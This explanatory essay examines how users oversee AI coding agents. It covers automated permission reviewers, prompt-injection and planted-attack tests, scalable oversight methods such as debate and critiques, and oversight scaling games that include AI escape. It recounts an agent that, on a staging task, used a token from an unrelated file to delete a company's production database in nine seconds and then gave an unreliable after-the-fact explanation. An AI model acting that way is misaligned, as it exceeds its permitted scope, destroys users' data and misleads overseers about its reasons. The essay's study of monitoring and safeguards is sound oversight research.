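Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the documentation for later versions, describes strict rules about consent. To clear a block, the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" is not enough without the name of the branch. The approval covers one action unless the user says it is a standing approval. A limit such as "don't push" stays in force until the user lifts it, even if the agent thinks its conditions have been met. These rules reduce the risk of assuming consent, but the user has to spell out more.

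The share of harmful departures that a reviewer catches, which was m in the earlier formula, is therefore the product of two numbers:

m = e × c

Here e is the share of departures that conflict with something the user has already expressed, in a message or by accepting a rule, and c is the share of those the reviewer catches. If e is 0.7 and c is 0.9, the reviewer catches 63 percent of all departures. A perfect reviewer would catch 70 percent, and the user would find out about the other 30 percent as late as before. Built-in rules raise e by covering wishes that nearly everyone shares, such as that an agent not delete a company's cloud storage, but they cannot cover which of two similar drafts this user wants to keep.

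A reviewer can protect unspoken wishes by blocking everything that the user has not specifically authorised, but it must then send many more decisions back to the user, which brings back the delay. An automated reviewer therefore removes the delay only for wishes that the user has already expressed. In auto mode, Claude Code also nudges the agent to keep working instead of stopping for clarifying questions, unless the task explicitly relies on them. This reduces interruptions but gives the user fewer chances to express wishes that the reviewer could apply.

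In an independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the instructions did not settle how far the agent could go or how much risk it could take. Auto mode missed 81 percent of the resulting unsafe actions and blocked 32 percent of the safe actions that its classifier evaluated. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference between their 81 percent and Anthropic's 17 percent to the kind of work tested and do not consider the results contradictory. They deliberately chose tasks that made e small, and ordinary requests presumably fall between the two sets of tasks. They tested the April 2026 version of auto mode, which Anthropic has since changed.

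Yue's order not to act until she said so would have been easier for such a reviewer to apply, because she had stated it clearly. Claude Code's classifier would treat an order like that as a reason to block an action. But the classifier finds the order by rereading the conversation at each check, and Anthropic warns that compaction can remove the message containing the limit. The agent and its reviewer could then lose the instruction at the same time. A user who needs a guarantee has to store the limit as a fixed rule outside the conversation.

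### Later tests and wider use

Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview on 24 March 2026 and made it generally available on 10 July. On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several individual and team plans. Later versions made it the default for interactive sessions on every plan, with exceptions such as organisations that use a special configuration for health data. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week for users on Pro, Max and Team plans.

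OpenAI takes a similar approach with its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that takes over approvals from the user. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and the reviewer judges only requests to go outside it. OpenAI's documentation calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because changing the reviewer does not extend what the agent may reach. By OpenAI's count, sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval, and the reviewer approves around 99 percent of requests. Like the 97 percent approval rate among Claude Code's users, this rate is poor evidence of the quality of the reviews.

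Anthropic published further tests in August, including the one in which auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands shown to paid testers. In another, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, planted synthetic attacks in records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public, and its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent across the attacks Anthropic had seen and a second set Apollo had withheld. The attacks were deliberately malicious, so neither miss rate is an estimate for everyday work.

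Anthropic also paid a firm called Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. But even without auto mode, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average, or less than once in 720 attempts, so the test could hardly measure what the reviewer added. A reviewer's effect is clearer in the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded 19 percent of the time when the model had full access and 5.8 percent with Codex's reviewer, a reduction of about two-thirds. A competitor paid for that comparison, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

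In a fourth test, Anthropic had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 2.4 percent of the flagged sessions in auto mode and 6.3 percent of those with manual approval. Users chose their own mode and may have given the agent different work in each. Both figures are shares of flagged sessions, so they do not show how often harm occurred across all sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the share for auto mode would be lower even if it prevented no harm.

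All of these figures come from Anthropic or from firms it worked with. The programmer Simon Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it still missed 11 percent of the testers' dangerous commands. He wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results, and said he would put his own effort into running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that an outside researcher demonstrated successful attacks later in August, though only in small samples.

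Anthropic says that users of auto mode in its business plans produce about 25 percent more pull requests, but more productive developers may have adopted it sooner. If auto mode is the cause, it moves some of the user's work from approving commands to reviewing finished code, and the company that He and colleagues studied was already short of reviewers.

### Caution that adjusts to results

Anthropic sets how cautious auto mode is by wording its instructions and testing the result. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose a method that adjusts caution automatically and can guarantee a limit on the average rate of harm. At each step, the agent proposes several actions, including a safe default such as doing nothing. Several weaker models, the overseers, score each proposal. The system then takes the action a with the highest value of

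U(a) − λ × Δ(a)

where

- U(a) is how useful the agent considers the action;
- Δ(a) is a penalty, found by taking the difference between each overseer's score for the action and its score for the safe default, ignoring the sign, and adding up these differences;
- λ is the level of caution.

An action gets a large penalty if the overseers' scores for it are far from their scores for the safe default, so the overseers do not have to agree on which action is best. The penalty is weighted by λ. At λ = 0 the agent ignores the overseers, and at a high enough λ it always takes the default.

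After each action, the system learns how harmful the result was, on a scale from 0 to 1, and updates λ:

new λ = λ + η × (harm − α)

Here α is the rate of harm the user will accept and η sets how fast caution changes. If α is 5 percent and η is 0.3, a fully harmful action raises λ by 0.285, and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel out one fully harmful action, so λ stays level when one action in 20 is fully harmful.

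Overman and Bayati prove that the average harm over the first n actions is at most

α + (K + D)/n

where D is the largest number of steps by which a result can be late. K is a constant that depends on η and on how far λ starts below the level at which the agent always takes the safe default. Suppose K is 11. Without delay, the limit is 8.7 percent after 300 actions and 5.1 percent after 10,000. If results arrive up to 100 actions late, the limits are 42 percent and 6.1 percent. Multiplying the formula by n shows that the delay raises the limit on total harm by at most D, the equivalent of one fully harmful action for each action taken while waiting. This is the agent's exposure again, and it matters much more in a short task than in a long one.

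The guarantee limits harm but does not cover how useful the agent will be. Late results can still push λ too far towards caution. If ten reports of harm arrive after λ is already high enough, they raise it further, and at a 5 percent target the agent needs 190 harmless results to bring it back down.

The proof holds for any situations the agent meets, even ones chosen by an adversary, but it assumes that the safe default never causes harm. That is reasonable when the default is to leave an inbox alone, but less so when the agent is defending a server against an attack. The overseers must also score every other action at least slightly differently from the default, or a cautious system could never rule that action out. The most demanding assumption is that the system learns how harmful each action was. For most work with a single user, someone has to judge that, so the method still needs human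 feedback or a substitute for it. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that in many real settings such judgments arrive only occasionally or come from another model that makes mistakes.

The researchers tested the method on 300 real software problems. An agent wrote a high-effort, a medium-effort and a low-effort solution to each, with the low-effort one as the safe default. In about half the cases, the researchers secretly told the agent to put a security flaw into the high-effort solution. Ten calls to a weaker model served as overseers, each given the proposed code and four random files from the project.

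| Accepted rate of flawed solutions | Actual rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the safe default | 0% | 12.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The actual rate stayed close to the target, but the agent lost most of the benefit of its better work. At the 5 percent target, it solved only 2.3 percentage points more problems than with the safe default, out of a possible gain of 17. The researchers knew at once whether each chosen solution contained a flaw, because they had planted the flaws. In ordinary use, a flaw designed to look like a normal coding choice might go unnoticed for months.

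The method did better in a text adventure that scores ethical violations. With a target of 15 percent, violations fell from 21.5 to 12.7 percent of steps, and the agent earned about as much reward as without oversight. Here too, a model judged each step immediately.

Overman and Bayati say the method is less suited to very rare catastrophes, because it controls an average. An agent could stay within a 5 percent limit and still delete a user's only copy of their records. The method adjusts only how cautious the agent is, and people still have to define what counts as harm.

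### Who corrects the reviewer

A user who disagrees with one of auto mode's blocks can tell the agent to try again, but to change later verdicts, the user has to change the reviewer's rules. Anthropic has users write these rules in ordinary prose, as they would explain their systems to a new engineer. Some rules name places the reviewer can trust. Others list actions it must always block, those it should block unless the user specifically asks for them, and exceptions.

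Such corrections are rarer than answers to prompts, and each affects many more actions. Suppose a user names a company storage area as trusted and forgets that one folder in it is public. The agent copies ten private files a day into that folder for two weeks. With manual approval, the user might have approved all 140 copies, but would have had 140 chances to notice the mistake. Leaving one keyword out of the settings can also do a lot of damage, because without it a user's own list of rules replaces Anthropic's built-in list of the same kind.

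The user is also much more likely to learn that the reviewer wrongly blocked an action than that it wrongly allowed one. Claude Code announces blocked actions and keeps a list of them, and after several blocks it may offer to help describe the user's systems so that fewer occur. A harmful action that the reviewer allowed looks the same as any other allowed action until the damage shows. Most user corrections are therefore likely to loosen the rules, even if the reviewer is already too lenient.

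A single user could find some of the harmful actions a reviewer allows by checking a random sample, but would have to read a great many. If one action in 500 is harmful and the reviewer misses 17 percent of those, about one in 2,900 allowed actions is harmful. At 16 seconds each, reading 100 allowed actions takes 27 minutes and has about a 3 percent chance of finding a harmful one. A developer with many users can examine far more, as Anthropic did with its flagged sessions, but Anthropic used a model to grade them. That model can make the same mistakes as the reviewer, much as a reward model's mistakes can go unnoticed until people judge new behaviour.

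On the other hand, the user can read a rule while no agent is running, discuss it with a colleague and change it before it affects anything. Claude Code can also use a model to check for ambiguous or redundant rules. Users may review a few rules more carefully than hundreds of commands. They seem to review plans more carefully than commands, but Anthropic's comparison of the two did not include rules.

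Extra time helps most with mistakes that a careful reader can find in the rule itself. The rule about the storage area looks fine to anyone who doesn't know about the public folder, and the order to make as many bottles as possible also looked fine in the spring. Users therefore still need to see some individual actions, and auto mode lets them choose which. Claude Code still prompts the user when a rule requires it to ask before a certain kind of command, and a rule that forbids a command applies before the classifier checks it. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

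## Scalable oversight methods and the time they save

An automated reviewer still leaves some decisions to the user, and these are often the hardest to judge, such as whether a long piece of work is correct. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI work that takes too long or is too hard for them to judge unaided. Researchers have mostly studied whether these methods make human judgments more accurate. The time each judgment takes also matters when an agent keeps working while the user decides.

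### An objective too expensive to check often

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) illustrates the problem with a robot that cleans offices. The best measure of its work might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the result closely for a few hours. Nobody has that much time for every training example, so developers have to use quicker signals, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot that learns only from visible dirt can score well by hiding the mess under a rug.

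"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" made semi-supervised reinforcement learning its main proposal for scalable oversight. In this setup, the agent sees its true reward for only a small share of its attempts but has to do well in all of them. It uses those few attempts to learn which easily obtained signals predict the true reward, and when they stop predicting it. As a first test, the paper suggested giving an agent its reward on a random 10 percent of attempts and checking whether it learned nearly as quickly as with a reward every time.

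This remedies scarce feedback, which is different from late feedback. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 product descriptions. One user reads every hundredth one as soon as it is finished, and another reads all 1,000 a week later. If the agent gets every price wrong, the first user finds out after 100 descriptions and the second after all 1,000. If the agent makes a single unusual mistake, the first user will probably never see it, while the second finds it a week late.

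When each judgment takes hours, feedback is often both scarce and late. Halving the time per judgment helps with both problems, while learning from fewer judgments helps only with scarcity because each judgment still takes as long.

Amodei and colleagues discussed speed in a separate section, on agents that try out actions they do not yet understand. They wrote that a person could check the risky actions, but that the agent might need to take too many of them, or take them "too fast for humans to judge them". The agent would also need something safe to do while it waited.

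Later definitions put more weight on the difficulty of judging. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) gives speed and complexity as reasons people cannot monitor every action, and treats oversight of very capable AI more as a safety problem than as a way to save effort. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists the cost of frequent evaluation and the difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour as separate challenges. None of these definitions includes a deadline for the judgment.

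### Critiques

The simplest kind of help is a critique. One model does the work, another flags possible errors, and a person decides whether they are real. In the photo archive example, a critic could report that beach photos are appearing under January because the agent has swapped the day and the month. Without help, the user took two minutes to notice the problem and another minute and a half to work out the cause. If reading and confirming the critique takes half a minute, the latency falls from 5.5 minutes to 2.5, and the agent moves 75 files instead of 165 before it stops.

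Critics often have evidence to work with. In most of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those runs no agent acted on it. They concluded that having an independent model read this evidence was one of the controls that could have addressed most of the failures, but they did not test it.

False alarms use up some of the time that critiques save. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier studies in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code but sometimes reported flaws that did not exist. If an AI critic raises ten objections an hour, nine of them false, and each takes half a minute to check, the user spends four and a half minutes an hour on false alarms.

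Elasky and colleagues' experiment tested when a critic helps a judge that is weaker than the model it is judging. A strong model answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its answer. A critic agreed or disagreed, and after a second round of arguments a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the same judge also assessed answers using only the arguments of the model that proposed them. The experiment covered five pairs of models, 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles.

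The critic clearly helped in three of the five pairs. The judges in those pairs improved by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. They improved mainly by accepting fewer wrong answers, the kind of mistake that lets a bad action through. In the other two pairs, the critic was hardly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of checking it. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

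Removing the second round of arguments made no measurable difference. If the same is true of people, a user could get most of the benefit from one short objection without reading a whole exchange. But every judge in this experiment was an AI model, so the experiment did not measure how long people take to read the arguments.

### Debate

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in 2018, on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

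Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little of a debate the judge needs to read. In a procedure called cross-examination, one debater writes out the result of every step in a computation. The other either accepts the whole computation or points to one step that does not follow from its inputs, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation with m steps, the judge has to read at most

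log₂(m) + 3 bits

where a bit is a single 0 or 1. The logarithm is the number of bits needed to identify the disputed step. The other three are the step's two inputs and its claimed result. For a computation of about a million steps, the judge reads 23 bits.

Suppose an agent adds up 1,000 invoices. At ten seconds per invoice, the user would need almost three hours to check them all. If a second model flags that the agent entered invoice 412 as $9,100 instead of $1,900, the user can check that invoice in ten seconds. Nearly all of the time saved is time the user would have spent finding out what went wrong.

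The theorem measures the judge's work in bits, but the judge may need a second or an hour to decide a single bit. It also assumes that the honest debater always finds the error. If the second model overlooks invoice 412, the user may approve a wrong total. Finally, simple logic has to be able to settle each step. It can check an invoice, but it can't determine whether a hotel is quiet enough for this user.

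Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate and related methods on 507 people. The questions were about little-known facts in science and technology, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only paid for research into them. In the basic version, people chose an answer, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Among people who heard from only one model, which argued for an assigned answer, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

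The debate group's gain is weak evidence that debate helps. The group's accuracy started below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so it would probably have risen even if everyone had guessed again. After the debate, 53 of 92 people answered correctly, which is too few to rule out guessing. A larger sample, which includes people who later discussed the debate in groups, provides stronger evidence, with 61.3 percent accuracy after the debate. In that sample, judgments with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74 percent of the time. A user could therefore act on the confident judgments and spend longer on the others.

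The main results cover accuracy and confidence but not how long people took. The two debaters each had three turns of up to 100 words, so a full debate takes two and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute. The photo agent would move another 75 files in that time. Debate therefore slows the decision, even if it improves it, and is better suited to an action awaiting approval than to one already under way.

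Spending longer did not necessarily help. Some participants discussed the debate in small groups for three to ten minutes, but their accuracy stayed at about 62 to 63 percent. Combining people's separate votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent without discussion, but a single user would have to find other people to vote.

An AI judge would save the time a human spends reading, but debate did not reliably make the AI judges more accurate. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, although that drop could be due to chance.

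### Breaking the work into parts

Amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed in 2018, divides a question too hard for a person into easier ones. Copies of a model answer these, and the person combines the answers. The developer then trains a new model to give the combined answer directly, and that model helps with harder questions in the next round. Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in the same year, applies a similar idea to evaluation. People judge an agent's work with the help of other agents already trained on parts of the evaluation, and the people's judgments are used to train the next reward model.

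Suppose an agent writes a 40-page report recommending one of six suppliers, and the user would need two hours to check it. Helper models could separately check the prices, delivery times and licences, and give the user ten short findings. If each finding takes three minutes to review, the user needs half an hour. The user spends 90 fewer minutes understanding the work, but has to wait for the helpers first. That wait is short if the helpers can all work at once, and longer if one needs another's answer.

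Each part also adds a chance of error. If a conclusion depends on 20 parts, each with an independent 98 percent chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is about 67 percent.

Some parts may also be as hard to judge as the whole. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how much an experiment on one AI system reveals about whether another is secretly working against its developers. Similarly, all ten findings in the supplier report may be correct, but the user still has to decide how much one late delivery last year should count against a low price. Breaking up the work helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, and the paper treats this as an open question for difficult safety research.

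### Training a strong model on a weaker judge's labels

In weak-to-strong training, a developer trains a model on labels from a weaker judge, which is expected to make mistakes. Researchers then test whether the model becomes more accurate than the judge. They usually use a small model as the judge so that they can compare its labels with known answers. Elasky and colleagues cite work by Burns and colleagues as evidence that weak supervision can bring out a strong model's abilities.

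For example, a user quickly labels 500 emails as important or unimportant and gets 50 wrong. If the mistakes are scattered, a strong model may learn the pattern in the other 450 and classify many of the 50 correctly. If all 50 are messages from the user's bank that the user marked as unimportant without opening, the model will probably learn to classify the bank's messages as unimportant.

This method saves time before the agent starts work, because quick, imperfect labels may be good enough. It does not help the user notice, understand or decide anything while the agent is running, although a better-trained agent should need fewer corrections. A systematic mistake in the user's labels may even take longer to notice, because the agent's behaviour matches what the user told it.

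### How success falls as the gap in ability grows

In all of these methods, a weaker party oversees a stronger one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how the chance of success depends on the gap in ability between the two. AI models of different strengths played four games in which one side attempted oversight and the other tried to defeat it. The researchers measured general ability in Elo points, a rating scale from chess on which a player 400 points weaker should win about 9 percent of the time.

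| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side after hearing two debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden harmful behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

A judge guessing at random would be right half the time in debate, while random play almost never wins the other three games, so debate may not be as far ahead as it appears.

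These estimates include the benefit of nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one. Engels and colleagues calculated how many levels would give the best chance of success in each game. Adding levels makes each one easier by narrowing the gap between models, but every level has to work. If three levels each succeed 90 percent of the time, all three would succeed together only 73 percent of the time. Even with the best number of levels, the estimated success rates fell further when the overseen system was stronger.

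The percentages come from lines fitted to the game results, and real oversight may behave differently. The researchers instructed the models to misbehave, and many of the hidden flaws in the code would have been obvious to a person. No people played, so the study doesn't measure human time either. More encouragingly, more capable judges did better in Debate, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. A user might therefore gain more from a better assistant than they lose from a more persuasive agent, at least in that game.

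### What people see in an agent's record

Many users have no critic or debate to help them and rely on the agent's own record of its actions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how people read such records, with 12 participants in each, and timed the participants in the second and third.

In the first study, people ran three tasks at once using the standard display in Magentic-UI, which shows the plan, a description of every action, short summaries and screenshots. Nearly everyone got the aquarium task wrong. People and agents together also failed in five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes from a website and one of nine attempts to order a pizza. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the record, which listed three items added to the cart, but the cart contained only two. Many participants found the record long and repetitive. One said it was hard to go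 back after missing something, which suggests that checking late may also take longer.

The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. The researchers made the summaries by hand, and people decided whether the agent's answer was correct.

| Summary | Wrong answers identified | All answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's actions | 39% | 57% | 6.5 min |
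| Short text with links to the evidence | 52% | 63% | 6.5 min |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 77% | 8.7 min |

People were most accurate with the checklist, but also slowest. They often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable, and the flowchart drew the most attention to that process. The comparison is rough because each summary was used on different tasks and the times include thinking aloud.

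In the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full record and compared this version with the standard display. Participants had a soft limit of five minutes per answer.

| | Standard display | Linked checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 233 s | 221 s |
| Average time when the person found an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Confidence in a wrong answer they accepted, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

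The detailed results imply that people found 13 of the 24 wrong answers whether they used the standard display or the checklist. Accuracy was slightly higher with the checklist only because people rejected no correct answers with it, compared with two with the standard display.

When participants found an error, the checklist cut the time they took to notice and understand it by about 41 seconds. An agent that takes a step every 20 to 60 seconds would take one or two fewer steps before the user understood the error. Participants' greater confidence may further delay correction of the 11 errors they missed. Participants could use a web browser freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the difference between the displays.

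### Is checking easier than doing?

Some kinds of work are much easier to check than to do. Finding a lock's combination can take hours, but trying a proposed combination takes seconds. If most of an agent's work were like this, a user with good assistance could keep up with an agent that works much faster than they do. The opposing view is that assistance improves each of the user's judgments, but the user is still the slowest part of the process.

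Bowman and colleagues' experiment supports the first view. People who discussed difficult questions with an unreliable chat assistant did much better than either the assistant alone or unaided people. But in *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found a less encouraging explanation for some of the gain. On factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the assistant were less likely to answer correctly. Participants could have gained much of the benefit simply by answering the questions they knew and accepting the assistant's answers to the rest. This approach is quick, but it involves no checking, and it stops helping once the assistant knows everything the user knows.

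In their first study, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people questions that a version of GPT-4 answered correctly 75 percent of the time. Half read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. Reading the arguments helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online, and some also got its advice on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

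Checking an agent's work can also take longer than doing it. In *Taming Scylla* (2026), a coding agent finished a very simple task in 25 to 41 seconds, and three AI judges then took 128 to 178 seconds to grade the result. These figures come from single runs, and a harder task might have narrowed the difference. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) describes a mathematical method in which checking a computation took less work than repeating it only for the largest computations tested. Even for those, the system proving its answer did about 60 times as much work as the computation itself required.

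How much time critiques and debate save depends largely on whether a mistake is visible in one place. A wrong price is easy to confirm once somebody points to it. A missing supplier is much harder to notice, because nothing in the report is false and the user would have to repeat the search to find the omission. A participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study said they could check certain facts but not whether the agent's search had been complete. Critiques and debate can still help with omissions if another model names the missing supplier, since the user then has one specific claim to check.

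*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends independently checking only the claims that would change the decision if false. For a supplier report, the user might check the winner's price and licence and ignore the company histories. This can save more time than a better display, but it depends on knowing which claims matter. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also warns that extra AI judges add their own delay, and that a judge that declines to decide passes the work to a person or a slower check.

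The evidence on time suggests that the person remains the slowest part. The linked checklist reduced average checking time by about 5 percent, or 15 percent when people found an error. OpenAI reports that its newer model cut the time per simulated computer task by almost half. The tasks were different, so the comparison is loose, but assistance would have to save far more time to keep pace with faster agents.

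People who are short of time may also approve work they have not checked. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), participants had ten minutes to decide whether a court case met a list of requirements, a task that takes court staff about four minutes. If time ran out, the software marked every unfinished requirement as satisfied. An assistant that gave participants more to read could therefore have increased the number of unchecked approvals, even if everything it told them was correct.

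*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects human oversight to remain too expensive for every action of a very capable model, even with assistance. It proposes using cheaper AI judges for most of the oversight, though it acknowledges that they will be less accurate. At the speeds measured in the third Magentic-UI study, a user can check about 15 answers an hour with the standard display and 16 with the linked checklist. A user whose agent produces hundreds of answers a day has to choose which ones to read, and choosing well helps far more than switching displays.

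## Stopping an agent and undoing what it did

A user who reads only some of an agent's work will find some of its mistakes late. How much that matters depends on the undo window, the time during which the user can still reverse an action's effects at acceptable cost. Latency is tolerable for an action when

feedback latency < undo window

When a user undoes an agent's action, the latency includes the time the reversal takes. A user who spots a wrong payment an hour before the bank's deadline for reversing it, but needs two hours to reach the bank, will be too late.

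The table applies this condition to five actions. The latency of 5.5 minutes comes from the photo archive example, and three days is how long a user might take to respond over a long weekend. The windows are illustrative except for the 48 hours, which is how long the cloud provider Railway now gives customers to undo a deletion.

| Action | Undo window | Correction after 5.5 minutes | Correction after three days |
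|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting a draft, with old versions available for 30 days | 30 days | In time | In time |
| Deleting a database on Railway | 48 hours | In time | Too late |
| Scheduling a payment for the next morning | 12 hours | In time | Too late |
| Sending an email that the mail program holds for 30 seconds | 30 seconds | Too late | Too late |
| Permanently deleting the only backup | None | Too late | Too late |

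A faster user could still catch the email. The backup can't be recovered once it is deleted, so only a safeguard that acts before the deletion, such as an approval gate, can save it.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted PocketOS's production database, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking, and it kept its data with Railway. Its founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the day after the deletion.

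By that account, the agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a test version of the service, when it ran into a login problem. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at Railway. It found the token it needed, a password for programs, in an unrelated file. The volume held the live data, and deleting it took one request and nine seconds.

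Crane publicly alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent Saturday helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Meanwhile, drivers were arriving to collect cars, and there was no record of their reservations.

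Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree on the central event but differ on some of its causes.

| | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| The deletion | One request deleted the volume without asking for confirmation | Confirms this and prints the same command |
| The backups | They were on the same volume and went with it | They only looked unavailable, and Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters |
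| The token | He made it to manage web addresses, and nothing warned him that it could delete data | It covered the whole account. Narrower tokens existed, but the process did not make the choice obvious |
| The outcome | No answer on recovery after 30 hours | Railway recovered the database, and the customer has all their data |

Crane later confirmed the recovery in a post on 27 April, three days after the deletion, which Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces. The nine seconds, the ten minutes and the agent's task come only from Crane's account, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. The agent's "confession" is even weaker evidence. The agent claimed it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment, but it wrote this after Crane asked for an explanation, so its account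 may be plausible without giving the actual cause.

PocketOS could not have counted on getting its data back. Another customer had lost a volume through the same interface on 13 April. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told the customer that such deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made on Railway's website. At least one Railway employee therefore knew this before the agent deleted PocketOS's data.

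Railway has since closed it. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published on 1 May, announced that deletions that a program requests now also wait 48 hours. Abdelwahab adds that the company now delays deleting the backups too.

### What would have saved the database

A faster human response would have made almost no difference. Only someone already watching the screen could have read the command and interrupted it within nine seconds. Once Railway had carried it out, Crane's speed did not matter. A faster response from Railway would have helped more, because Crane's customers spent most of the three days waiting for the recovery.

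A token with narrower permissions could have stopped the deletion. Railway's tokens can cover an account, a workspace, a project or one environment within a project. A token for the staging environment could not have touched the live data. But if Crane needed the token to manage the web addresses of his live service, limiting it to one environment would still have left the live database exposed. He would have needed a token that could only change addresses, which he asks for in his post.

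Delayed deletion would have worked even with the overpowered token. Ten minutes is about a third of one percent of 48 hours, so Crane would have had ample time to cancel. The service might still have gone down until he cancelled, which a narrower permission would have prevented. But narrowing permissions doesn't help when the agent needs the power it misuses. An agent whose job is to remove old databases must be able to delete them, and will sometimes pick the wrong one.

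Crane also wants services to require a confirmation that an agent cannot give by itself, such as a reply to a text message. The request would have reached him before the deletion instead of after it. But it would have protected the data only if he had read the message properly, and most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command when prompted.

### Ways to keep an action reversible

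The simplest method is to hold each action for a while before it takes effect. Suppose an agent sends 20 emails an hour and the mail program holds each for 15 minutes. On average, five messages are waiting at any moment, and a user with a latency of 5.5 minutes can still cancel a bad one. However, holding messages slows the agent down. If it has to send ten messages in turn to agree on a delivery date, the holds alone add two and a half hours.

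Railway offers a version without a timer, in which changes to a project collect in a list and take effect only when the user deploys them. A timer lets the agent continue while the user is away, but it means the user's silence counts as consent. Requiring the user to deploy changes is safer but can hold up the work indefinitely.

Reversible deletion lets an agent carry on as if data were gone while the service keeps the data for a set period. Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* describes a trash folder that keeps deleted projects for 30 days unless someone empties it sooner. An agent with permission to empty the trash can therefore make a deletion permanent before the 30 days are up. Roboflow also cancels any training jobs that are running when a project goes into the trash, so restoring the project may not recover all the interrupted work.

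Keeping deleted data takes up space. If an agent deletes 20 gigabytes a day, the trash will hold 40 gigabytes with a 48-hour retention period and 600 gigabytes with a 30-day one. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a Railway customer complains that a deleted volume still counts towards their storage limit, so they cannot reinstall the program they removed. Retention is also a problem for anyone who deletes a file because it is confidential, since the file survives until the retention period ends.

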